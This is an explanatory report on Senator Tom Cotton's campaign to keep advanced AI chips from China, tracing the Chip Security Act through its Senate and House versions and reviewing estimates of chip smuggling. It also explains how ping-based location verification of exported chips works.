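# Senator Tom Cotton on AI Chip Exports and Competition with China

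## Tom Cotton and his case for treating AI as a contest with China

Tom Cotton is a Republican senator from Arkansas and, since January 2025, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies. He wants to keep advanced American AI chips out of China, and in May 2025 he introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop such chips from reaching China through other countries. Cotton left a law practice in 2005 to join the Army and served two combat tours, in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Red Flag Warning*, a review of his 2025 book on China. He then spent two years in the House of Representatives and, according to the Hoover Institution, has served in the Senate since 2015. Beijing has sanctioned him, as Che noted in the *South China Morning Post*.

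Arkansas voters gave Cotton a third term on 3 November 2026. He won about 54 percent of the vote, with 481,495 votes to 377,108 for the Democrat Hallie Shoffner and 25,539 for Jeff Wadlin, according to the certified count in Newsroom America's *Sanders Declares Arkansas Congressional Election Results* (2026). His party lost the Senate to the Democrats, who won at least 51 of its 100 seats by the election-night count in Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Because the majority party chairs the committees, Cotton will give up the Intelligence chair when the new Senate meets in January 2027.

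### Chips, export controls and the routes to computing power

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers slightly, many times over, using huge quantities of text or images. Most of the work is multiplication that can run in parallel, which ordinary processors do slowly. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialised chips that do it fast, and AI developers link tens of thousands of them in data centres. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model for its users. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both training strong models and serving customers with the models it already has.

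Export controls are US rules that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. They can also apply to goods that are made abroad and never enter the United States, such as chips from a Taiwanese factory. In August 2020, for instance, Commerce barred the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from obtaining, without a licence, any chip developed or produced with American software or technology.

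The Biden administration imposed controls on advanced chips for China as a whole in 2022, according to Semafor. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the limits. Biden's later AI diffusion rule capped chip sales to most other countries. In the same week that Cotton introduced his bill, the Trump administration confirmed that it planned to repeal that rule, according to The Hill's *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip exports*. The timing matters for his case because fewer limits on sales to third countries make it more important that the chips stay there.

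Chinese developers can get American computing power in three ways, and a policy that closes one of them may leave the others untouched.

Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Cotton described Malaysia as a high-risk point for diversion, though he credited Malaysian officials with cracking down on it (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025).

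A licensed sale is one that the Commerce Department has approved, including a sale to a Chinese buyer. The department has changed its position on these sales. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and told the company in July that they could resume, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, later defended sales of another Nvidia chip, the H200, on The Hugh Hewitt Show. He argued that American policy denies China the leading chips and allows it the lagging ones.

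Remote access is the use of chips in another country over the internet. A Chinese company rents time in a foreign data centre, sends its data there and gets a trained model back, while the chips stay at their declared location. The Chip Security Act is aimed at diversion, so its location checks would not flag a licensed sale or a rented data centre.

### From Huawei to *Beat China*

Cotton became involved in chip policy through his earlier efforts to restrict Chinese telecoms companies. In early 2018 he and Marco Rubio, then a senator from Florida, introduced a bill to keep equipment made by Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE out of federal agencies. In January 2020 he proposed to stop sharing American intelligence with countries that let Huawei into their 5G phone networks.

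In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on sales of American parts to ZTE, after the company had misled officials about how it disciplined staff involved in illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and within weeks it had halted its main operations. President Trump, a fellow Republican of Cotton's, then agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and other conditions. Cotton and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, got an amendment restoring the penalties into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, which the Senate passed in June. In July negotiators from the two chambers removed the amendment and settled for limits on federal purchases from ZTE and Huawei. Cotton had lost on the main point, but he had seen how quickly losing American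 chips could halt a Chinese technology company's operations.

Cotton next sought federal money for chipmaking at home. In June 2020 he joined the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and others in introducing the American Foundries Act, which would have put about $25 billion into chip factories and research. Congress included much of the idea in that year's NDAA, which created a grant programme but did not fund it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funded those grants, but Cotton voted against it. Only some $52 billion of the act's roughly $280 billion was for chips, so one cannot infer from his vote that he had turned against chip subsidies as such.

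Between those two bills, Cotton's office set out the whole strategy in *Beat China* (2021), a plan for "targeted decoupling", which means deliberately reducing economic and technological ties with China in the sectors that matter most for security. The executive summary lists 44 recommendations. Two of the plan's four stated aims are to keep a technological advantage over China and to slow China's growth. Defenders of export controls often deny that slowing China's growth is their aim.

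Firms headquartered in the United States had 47 percent of world chip sales in 2019, but North America had only 11 percent of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, compared with 77 percent in Asia. To address this mismatch, Cotton's staff proposed federal grants to rebuild domestic production. They also wanted to ban the sale of cutting-edge chips to every Chinese entity, whereas the rules at the time singled out companies such as Huawei. Under their plan, Chinese firms could still buy older "legacy" chips unless they were on the Commerce Department's blacklist (the Entity List) or designated as military companies.

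The staff saw that a ban on chips alone would encourage Chinese firms to design and make their own, so they wanted to cut off design software for all Chinese users, along with chipmaking machinery. Allies would join a small export-control group modelled on CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated limits on sales to communist countries. If that failed, Washington could sanction foreign sellers. In October 2022 the Biden administration adopted much of this approach, with controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China as a whole.

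Cotton also distrusted BIS, the office that would have to carry out the plan. When he presented the plan in February 2021, he argued for moving BIS out of Commerce and into a department "that puts national security first", such as State (Cotton, 2021, *Cotton Unveils China Report at Reagan Institute*). He objected that Commerce exists to promote business, a complaint that long predates his quarrel with the present Commerce Secretary.

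### The argument on AI, premise by premise

Across his speeches and letters, Cotton argues that AI decides economic and military power, that Chinese companies serve the Chinese state, and that America's lead depends on chips. If all three premises are right, denying China the chips preserves that lead. The premises vary in strength and in how fully he has defended them.

He stated the first most directly in a June 2026 letter to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, which described the American advantage in AI as vital to economic strength, diplomacy, national security and military power (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Few people in Washington would dispute that AI matters for all four, but it is debatable whether having the best model is decisive. A country could have the best models and still lose ground to a rival whose cheaper models are built into more products.

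Cotton has come to accept much of this objection. In a letter to Lutnick of 29 July 2026, Cotton (2026) warned that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were winning customers as a "good enough" alternative to American ones. He cited one report's estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models, and complained that defence contractors write software with a coding tool based on one. He proposed a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models and support for open American models. He also argued that controls on computing power would limit China's ability to serve customers around the world. That is plausible for services that run in Chinese data centres, but the controls would do much less to limit the use of a model that a company in Ohio has downloaded and runs on its own American chips.

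The second premise, about Chinese companies, is his oldest. In his introduction to *Beat China* he wrote that the actions "or potential actions" of every Chinese firm are ultimately subordinate to the Party. He developed the point in his 2025 book, *Seven Things You Can't Say about China*, and at a public discussion of it that February, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *“Seven Things You Can’t Say about China” with Senator Tom Cotton* (2025). There he distinguished the video app TikTok from its American competitors on this ground alone. All of them have faults, he said, but TikTok's parent company must answer to Beijing. His only remark about AI in that discussion made a similar point, that the Chinese model DeepSeek would not answer a question about Tiananmen Square.

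Cotton argues for a ban on every Chinese buyer, rather than a blacklist of dangerous firms, because of the Party's power over Chinese companies. A critic would object that having this power is different from using it, and that most Chinese buyers of AI chips presumably want to run shopping sites or office software. Cotton's answer is that "potential actions" matter. If the Party can commandeer any firm's chips, the present owner's intentions offer no protection, and he told the Hudson audience that the Chinese state sees into its companies in a way that Washington does not. But he does not apply this reasoning to every chip. The exemption for legacy chips in *Beat China* would let ordinary Chinese companies keep buying them, which makes sense only if the chip's power matters as well as the buyer's loyalty.

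Cotton's emphasis has changed on the third premise. The semiconductor chapter of *Beat China* treats chips as the base for AI and other advanced technologies. But in the AI chapter, his staff named the quantity and quality of data a country can get as a key input. They worried that China could draw training data from its 1.4 billion people and its surveillance system, and they proposed agreements among allies to keep other countries' data away from Chinese firms. They also wanted to close American companies' AI laboratories in China and Chinese companies' laboratories in the United States, but none of the remedies in that chapter involved chips.

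By October 2025 Cotton had reversed his priorities. When he asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, Cotton (2025) described advanced chips as technology in which the United States still has "significant leverage". In the July 2026 letter he wanted to "deny Communist China the frontier" through strict controls on computing power and chipmaking equipment. The change was reasonable, because much of AI developers' progress between 2021 and 2025 came from larger training runs, and data is far harder to stop at a border than processors are.

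It is unclear whether the American lead in AI depends on chips. A group of senators told Lutnick in July 2025 that restricting leading-edge chips had been the "defining barrier" to Chinese parity in AI, in a letter reported by The National (2025). But Chinese models improved steadily under several years of controls, a trend Cotton himself called alarming in July 2026. Chinese laboratories may have found ways to manage with less hardware, which would weaken his case. Or they may have trained on diverted chips, licensed chips and chips in foreign data centres, in which case their progress would be due to leaks in the controls and would not mean that chips are unimportant. Cotton clearly favours the second explanation. He wrote in October 2025 that diversion "propels the growth" of China's AI industry, but he did not estimate how much of that growth it caused.

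### Nvidia's objection

The most serious opposition to the last step of Cotton's argument, that denying China chips will keep the United States ahead, comes from Nvidia and the Trump administration. They claim a ban hands the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent in four years.

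Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, and their money pays for Huawei's next chip. Their programmers learn to write for Huawei's hardware, which makes it harder to win them back. Meanwhile, Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for its own research. Eventually Huawei has a product good enough to sell in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was referring to this last stage when he warned of a "digital Belt and Road", after China's programme of building infrastructure abroad (Fortune, 2025). According to the same article, Lutnick wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

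Rhodium Group, a research firm, argues that a fixed limit stops doing any good once Huawei can match the best chip Nvidia is allowed to sell, and then only protects Huawei from competition. A "sliding scale" would instead let American firms sell better chips as Chinese chips improve. Sacks makes a version of this argument when he defends selling lagging chips.

Some evidence supports the objection. The investment bank Jefferies concluded in July 2025 that strict American controls had prompted China to build up its own chipmaking, with Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC making progress. But this cannot show that China would have held back without the controls. Well before the broad controls of 2022, Cotton's office pointed out in *Beat China* that Beijing already had a $150 billion plan for its chip industry and a target of making 70 percent of its own chips by 2025. Export controls may have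 sped up that effort, but they did not start it.

Cotton has sometimes answered Nvidia by ranking security above profit. Keeping chips from China "isn't about business", he wrote in a post quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Firms Will Be Held Accountable for AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), and he warned the company by name that anyone who evaded the controls would be held to account. That priority is fair, but it doesn't answer Nvidia's claim that the ban is bad for security as well.

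The 2021 plan gives the better reply. Cotton's staff conceded that most American chip companies made at least a quarter of their sales in China and might have to cut research if they lost them. They wanted the government to make up the difference with research money and new markets elsewhere. They also questioned the assumption that Washington would let foreign competitors take over the sales, and proposed the allied export group and the sanctions to prevent it. This deals well enough with Korean or European rivals but not with Huawei, because no export rule can stop a Chinese company from selling to its neighbours.

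A lack of the means to make good chips could stop Huawei, so the whole reply to Nvidia depends on the controls on machinery and design software. If those controls work, Huawei inherits a market that it cannot properly supply, and China stays behind. But if China can get around them, a chip ban gives Huawei both the customers and the time to serve them. Cotton seems to see the connection, since his July 2026 letter asks for controls on chips and on manufacturing equipment in the same sentence.

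By Cotton's own account, the advantage is temporary. His staff wrote in 2021 that a delay of "even a few years" would be worthwhile, and that within a decade China would probably have a more mature chip industry and be better able to withstand such pressure. More than half of that decade has passed. Cotton's dispute with the White House is therefore partly about timing, because he values the years of delay while the administration worries about the market afterward.

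Cotton and Lutnick are closer on exports to the rest of the world than their quarrel suggests. In a March 2026 letter that Cotton's office released, he and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan told Lutnick that the world's computing infrastructure must run on American technology, which means exporting chips "at scale". This is Lutnick's argument about China's dependence, applied to every other country. It also explains why Cotton presents checks on exported chips as helping American sales. If a buyer in Malaysia can show that the chips have not been moved elsewhere, Washington has less reason to refuse the sale.

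### Other risks from AI

Cotton's letters on AI are about losing to China or depending on it. He has said a little about other harms. In the June 2026 letter to Blanche, he asked for an investigation of what he described as a foreign campaign, led by the Chinese Communist Party, against American data centres. He also granted that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources, and supported "common sense" rules to protect affected communities.

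The phrase "the existential threat of AI" appears there once, as the title of a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. Cotton complained that two of the four panellists were affiliates of the Chinese government. He did not say whether he thought the threat was real.

The restrictions Cotton proposed in July 2026 concern Chinese models and the contractors who use them. *Beat China* says the United States and its partners should write international standards and ethics for AI before China does. In that document's AI chapter and the two letters of 2026, Cotton does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. He also neither asks for nor argues against rules on how American companies test and release their models.

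## What the Chip Security Act would require and how Congress changed it

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. He had earlier wanted to move BIS out of the Commerce Department, but the bill leaves almost everything to Commerce. Later House versions gave the department increasing discretion over how much checking to do.

### The bill as Cotton introduced it

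As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips in export class 3A090 and computers in class 4A090. The Commerce Department uses these classes for processors above certain levels of computing power and for the servers that contain them. Two related classes, 3A001.z and 4A003.z, cover equally powerful products that would otherwise be classified under an older heading. The bill also covers any successor to these classes, so Commerce could not remove products from the law's coverage by renumbering its list. Nvidia's data-centre chips are the main example, but the original definition has no exception for equally powerful chips sold for gaming.

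Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it to another foreign country or transfers it to a new user in the same foreign country. Cotton did not specify a method. A "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, provided it was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. The requirement would not cover chips already in a foreign data centre until someone re-exported or transferred them.

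Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would also face a reporting requirement, on the same 180-day schedule. They would have to tell BIS promptly if they got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it, which includes trying to fake the result of a location check. This requirement would be weak without the location checks, because exporters might never learn of a problem to report.

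Commerce and the Defense Department would then have a year to study further mechanisms. The bill lists ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing) and ways to "modify the functionality" of chips acquired illicitly. For each one, the departments would have to assess the cost, any loss of performance, any new security holes and what an adversary would spend to defeat it on a large scale. If Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have up to two more years to require it on exported chips. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) justifies this slower schedule by the years that chip companies need to develop a new generation.

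Finally, Commerce could check who owns an exported chip and where it is, and could keep a register of all covered chips with their locations and current users. It could require licence holders to supply the information. All of this is optional, so a Commerce Secretary could decide not to keep a register.

### More checking in exchange for more exports

The bill opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world and that supplying allies with computing power earns goodwill. The statement also says that better detection of smuggling should allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners.

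Cotton presented the bill the same way on the day he introduced it, saying the new measures would let the United States "continue to expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security". The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* calls the idea "trusted trade" with American partners.

Under this bargain, Commerce must impose the checks, but it only has to recommend looser controls to Congress once a year for several years, and nobody has to act on the recommendations. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate for a later House version, predicts that BIS would deny more export licences under the bill. It also predicts that few additional people would face penalties as a result, so the effect may be small. Still, exporters would probably feel the burden some time before they saw any benefit. Cotton's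 case is stronger if the alternative is not selling the chips at all.

### The kill-switch clause

Supporters of the bill have denied that it calls for kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, for instance, argues that opponents misrepresent the bill when they describe it as a plan for kill switches, geofencing or GPS tracking.

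Opponents were wrong that the introduced bill's first set of requirements included a kill switch, but they had some basis for worrying that the bill could lead to one. It also ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, and switching a chip off is an obvious way to do that. The Commerce Department would then have had to require whatever it found appropriate. Because the bill did not ban kill switches, the department could have mandated one without another vote in Congress.

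House drafters had responded by 15 July 2025 with a draft substitute for the *Chip Security Act* (2025), the earliest known version with a kill-switch clause. Under the clause, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The next known draft, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dates from 29 August. It keeps the clause and drops the study of ways to modify functionality. A June 2026 version has nearly the same wording.

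With this wording, Congress would make clear that it is not ordering a kill switch, but the drafts do not prohibit Commerce from requiring one. They also let Commerce study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

### The House versions

Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3447, a week after Cotton's bill. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the House bill, lists Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as the bill's co-lead. Huizenga, Foster and the six other original cosponsors were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*, they included the committee's chairman and senior Democrat, and the bill later reached 30 cosponsors. In the Senate, Cotton's cosponsors include Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who agrees with him on little else.

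The Senate and House bills originally set the same 180-day deadline. One difference was that only Cotton's bill gave the Defense Department a role in studying later mechanisms, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out.

The White House gave the idea some support in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that Commerce and other offices work with industry to explore using location verification to make sure advanced chips are not in countries of concern. The plan did not endorse the bill or call for mandatory verification, but House sponsors have relied on it heavily. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill directly supported the plan's recommendations and that the administration had given technical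 assistance with the bill.

The July 2025 draft had already made several of the changes that lasted. It moved the first deadline from 180 days to one year and listed methods that would count as chip security mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls and can account for all the chips
- ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a trusted server
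- other methods that Commerce finds reliable enough

The certification option would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad. The draft also added a requirement that Commerce assess foreign competitors' chips every year. Commerce could extend American export rules to those chips if they undermined the act and, if that failed, waive the act's requirements. These additions look like a response to Nvidia's warnings about Huawei.

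Huizenga offered the August draft as an amendment to the 2025 defence bill, the NDAA. The draft was unfinished and still contained a drafter's question about Commerce's register: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Congress passed the bill without the amendment.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The congressional entry reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* gives the same count and shows that it was a recorded vote. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the substitute's main provisions and compares them with the May 2025 text. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted passages support the comparison, and the Congressional Budget Office also describes audits,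 attestations and location trackers as alternatives. Deadlines in the table run from the day the bill becomes law, unless otherwise noted.

| Provision | Introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| What they check | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods | Any that verify location | Several options, including periodic audits |
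| Reports to BIS | Rule within 180 days; exporter reports credible information | Rule within one year; report when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion |
| Study of later mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Later mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | "Shall" require, within two years of the study | "May" require, within two years of the study |

The committee's version lengthened the deadlines. If it became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027. Rehman calculates that improved ones could take about four years, up from the three allowed in the introduced text. The August 2025 draft still used "shall" for the later mechanisms, so the change to "may" came between then and March. Rehman assumes that the chip industry pushed for the delays. That is plausible, since Huizenga credited "industry feedback", but he didn't tie it to any particular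 change.

I think the list of permitted methods matters more than the dates, at least if Commerce is reluctant. The department could choose periodic audits, and then no chip would have to be able to show where it is. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the bill after the vote for "implementing location verification", although the substitute only permits it. The substitute requires only that audits be "periodic". Audits can work, but as Rehman notes, they need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can have the right chips there on the day.

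The committee broadened the reporting rule in one way and narrowed it in another. Under its version, a failed check would itself trigger a report, after a reasonable time for repairs, so an exporter would have to report a chip that stopped responding even if it had heard nothing else about the chip. But the committee's rule concerns chips that have gone to a destination of concern, while the introduced text covered chips that had gone to the wrong user anywhere. Cotton's text would clearly cover a chip that moved from an approved company in Malaysia to an unapproved one next door, but it is doubtful that the House's would.

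The Budget Office estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. Ten seems very few if Commerce also intends to inspect data centres around the world itself, so it would probably rely on exporters to do the checking.

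### The 2027 defence bill

No Senate committee is known to have voted on Cotton's bill. It went to the Banking Committee on the day he introduced it, and its best chance of becoming law is now as part of the 2027 NDAA, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to it.

Huizenga prepared another version for this purpose, dated 28 June 2026. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) softens the committee's text further. Commerce would first have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends, and would then have to require them only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations". The rule on reporting diversion would become optional. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and it could not be directed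 to require physical changes to hardware. The amendment also excludes ordinary processors, network switches and chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

The waiver remains, but its conditions are tighter. Commerce would have to find that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing powers have not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

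By mid-July the Senate was planning to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to its own defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One was the AI OVERWATCH Act, from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would prohibit exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress, among other things, that the exports would not help unauthorised parties get remote access. The other, the MATCH Act, would bar sales of the most essential chipmaking machinery to those countries, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

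The package is much more valuable to Cotton than his own bill alone, because the other two bills cover licensed sales and China's ability to make its own chips. It would still allow sales of chips like the H200, which Washington approves case by case.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a 2027 defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, remained an obstacle because export controls fall under his committee. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last the three bills needed, and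 cited Bloomberg's report that leaders could release the defence package within days.

Cotton's bill is almost certainly one of the three. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still listed it among them in November. After Scott's approval, Banks named Cotton as one of the senators whose export-control legislation was "baked into" the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the defence bill, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. If it drops out of the package, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

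It is less clear which version Congress would pass. Newsroom America described a draft that allowed inspections, company attestations or pings, which fits the 2026 House texts but not the bill Cotton introduced. The two House texts also differ: the March version would make Commerce require reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version would make it require only what it had itself recommended.

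## Whether exported chips can be located, and the objections to requiring it

Supporters of the Chip Security Act claim that chips are smuggled on a large scale, that exporters can check where a chip is, that the cost is tolerable, and that foreign buyers will accept the checks. There is good evidence for the first two claims, but much less about how buyers would react.

### How many chips reach China illegally

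The best current estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

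Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, one based on diversions from the legal supply chain and the other on sales by Chinese dealers. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted that figure for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year). The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

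The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median guess is about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the 280,000 were exactly right, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million. About nine-tenths of the 280,000 also comes from two cases: the indictment of men linked to the server maker Super Micro, and press reporting on Megaspeed, the company Cotton asked Lutnick to investigate. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of them to China.

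Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's market-side model also follows CNAS's model, so a mistake in the CNAS assumptions about dealers would affect all three.

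Trade statistics are a better cross-check because they don't depend on guesses about dealers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers hiding the destination from Malaysian customs could explain the gap of about $3 billion, but customs agencies also record the same goods differently for innocent reasons.

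Nvidia disputes all this. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By October 2026 Nvidia had shifted to calling the diversion that governments and journalists had found "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" next to China's domestic computing power, in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, so Nvidia can fairly say they are unproven. But if they are broadly true, Nvidia is greatly understating the diversion, because the detected chips alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself.

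Smuggling may have slowed since 2025 because Washington has loosened some controls and investigators have disrupted several large operations. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range is large enough to justify some kind of check.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

GPS is a poor tool for finding a chip. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and anyone can fake them cheaply. Most supporters favour ping-based location verification, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out in detail in 2024. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a research group, and its paper adapts earlier work on checking where cloud companies store their customers' data. The check works as follows:

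1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. The chip can use the key to sign messages, and others can verify the signature without learning the key.
2. A "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it. Because nobody could have predicted the number, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
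4. The server stops the clock and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
5. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply T milliseconds later, the chip is at most 100 × T km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 ms, for example, the chip is within 200 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because that round trip would take at least 26 ms. The chip might not be in Singapore either, since a corner of Malaysia and some Indonesian islands are also within that radius, but that hardly matters for export controls on China.

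A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than physics allows. Delay makes the chip look farther away, when the smuggler needs it to look closer. A long delay also looks suspicious because, as Mulligan (2025) points out in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chip could then appear to be almost anywhere on Earth.

Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious check would assume that speed. In the Singapore example, the circle would grow to 300 km and the minimum delay from Shenzhen would fall to about 17 ms, which still leaves a clear gap. But IAPS found that this stricter limit would often fail to clear chips that were in the right place, perhaps more than half the time. Some systems estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. They draw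 tighter circles, but someone with an unusually direct connection can then make a chip look nearer than it is.

A slow reply from a chip proves very little about where it is. IAPS used real network measurements to compare a chip in Tokyo with one in Shanghai, both answering a server in Osaka. The Tokyo chip's one-way time of 4.665 ms put it within 933 km of the server, which effectively ruled out China. The Shanghai chip's time of 24.24 ms put it within 4,848 km, a range that also includes Tokyo. Internet traffic also takes strange routes, and average round trips from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as those from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far. A fast reply can therefore clear a chip, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

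Another proposal, the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would reduce false alarms by having each server ping a chip about 20 times and keep the fastest result. The system would flag a chip only after a pattern of bad readings over hours or days. The proposal cites a European experiment that used 80 landmark servers to locate computers to within 100 km.

All of this depends on the key staying in the chip. If someone copied the key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place, and the timing would measure the distance to that device instead. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, told Mulligan that Nvidia's keys are part of the chip and hard to remove. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract them. They propose identifying each chip by small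 physical differences in its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 percent of chips. The results are promising but still far from a system for hundreds of thousands of chips.

The servers also have to be trustworthy and located where their operators claim. Operators can spread them across several companies and use methods that still work if a few machines are compromised. Relying on servers inside China would be unwise because the state could physically access them.

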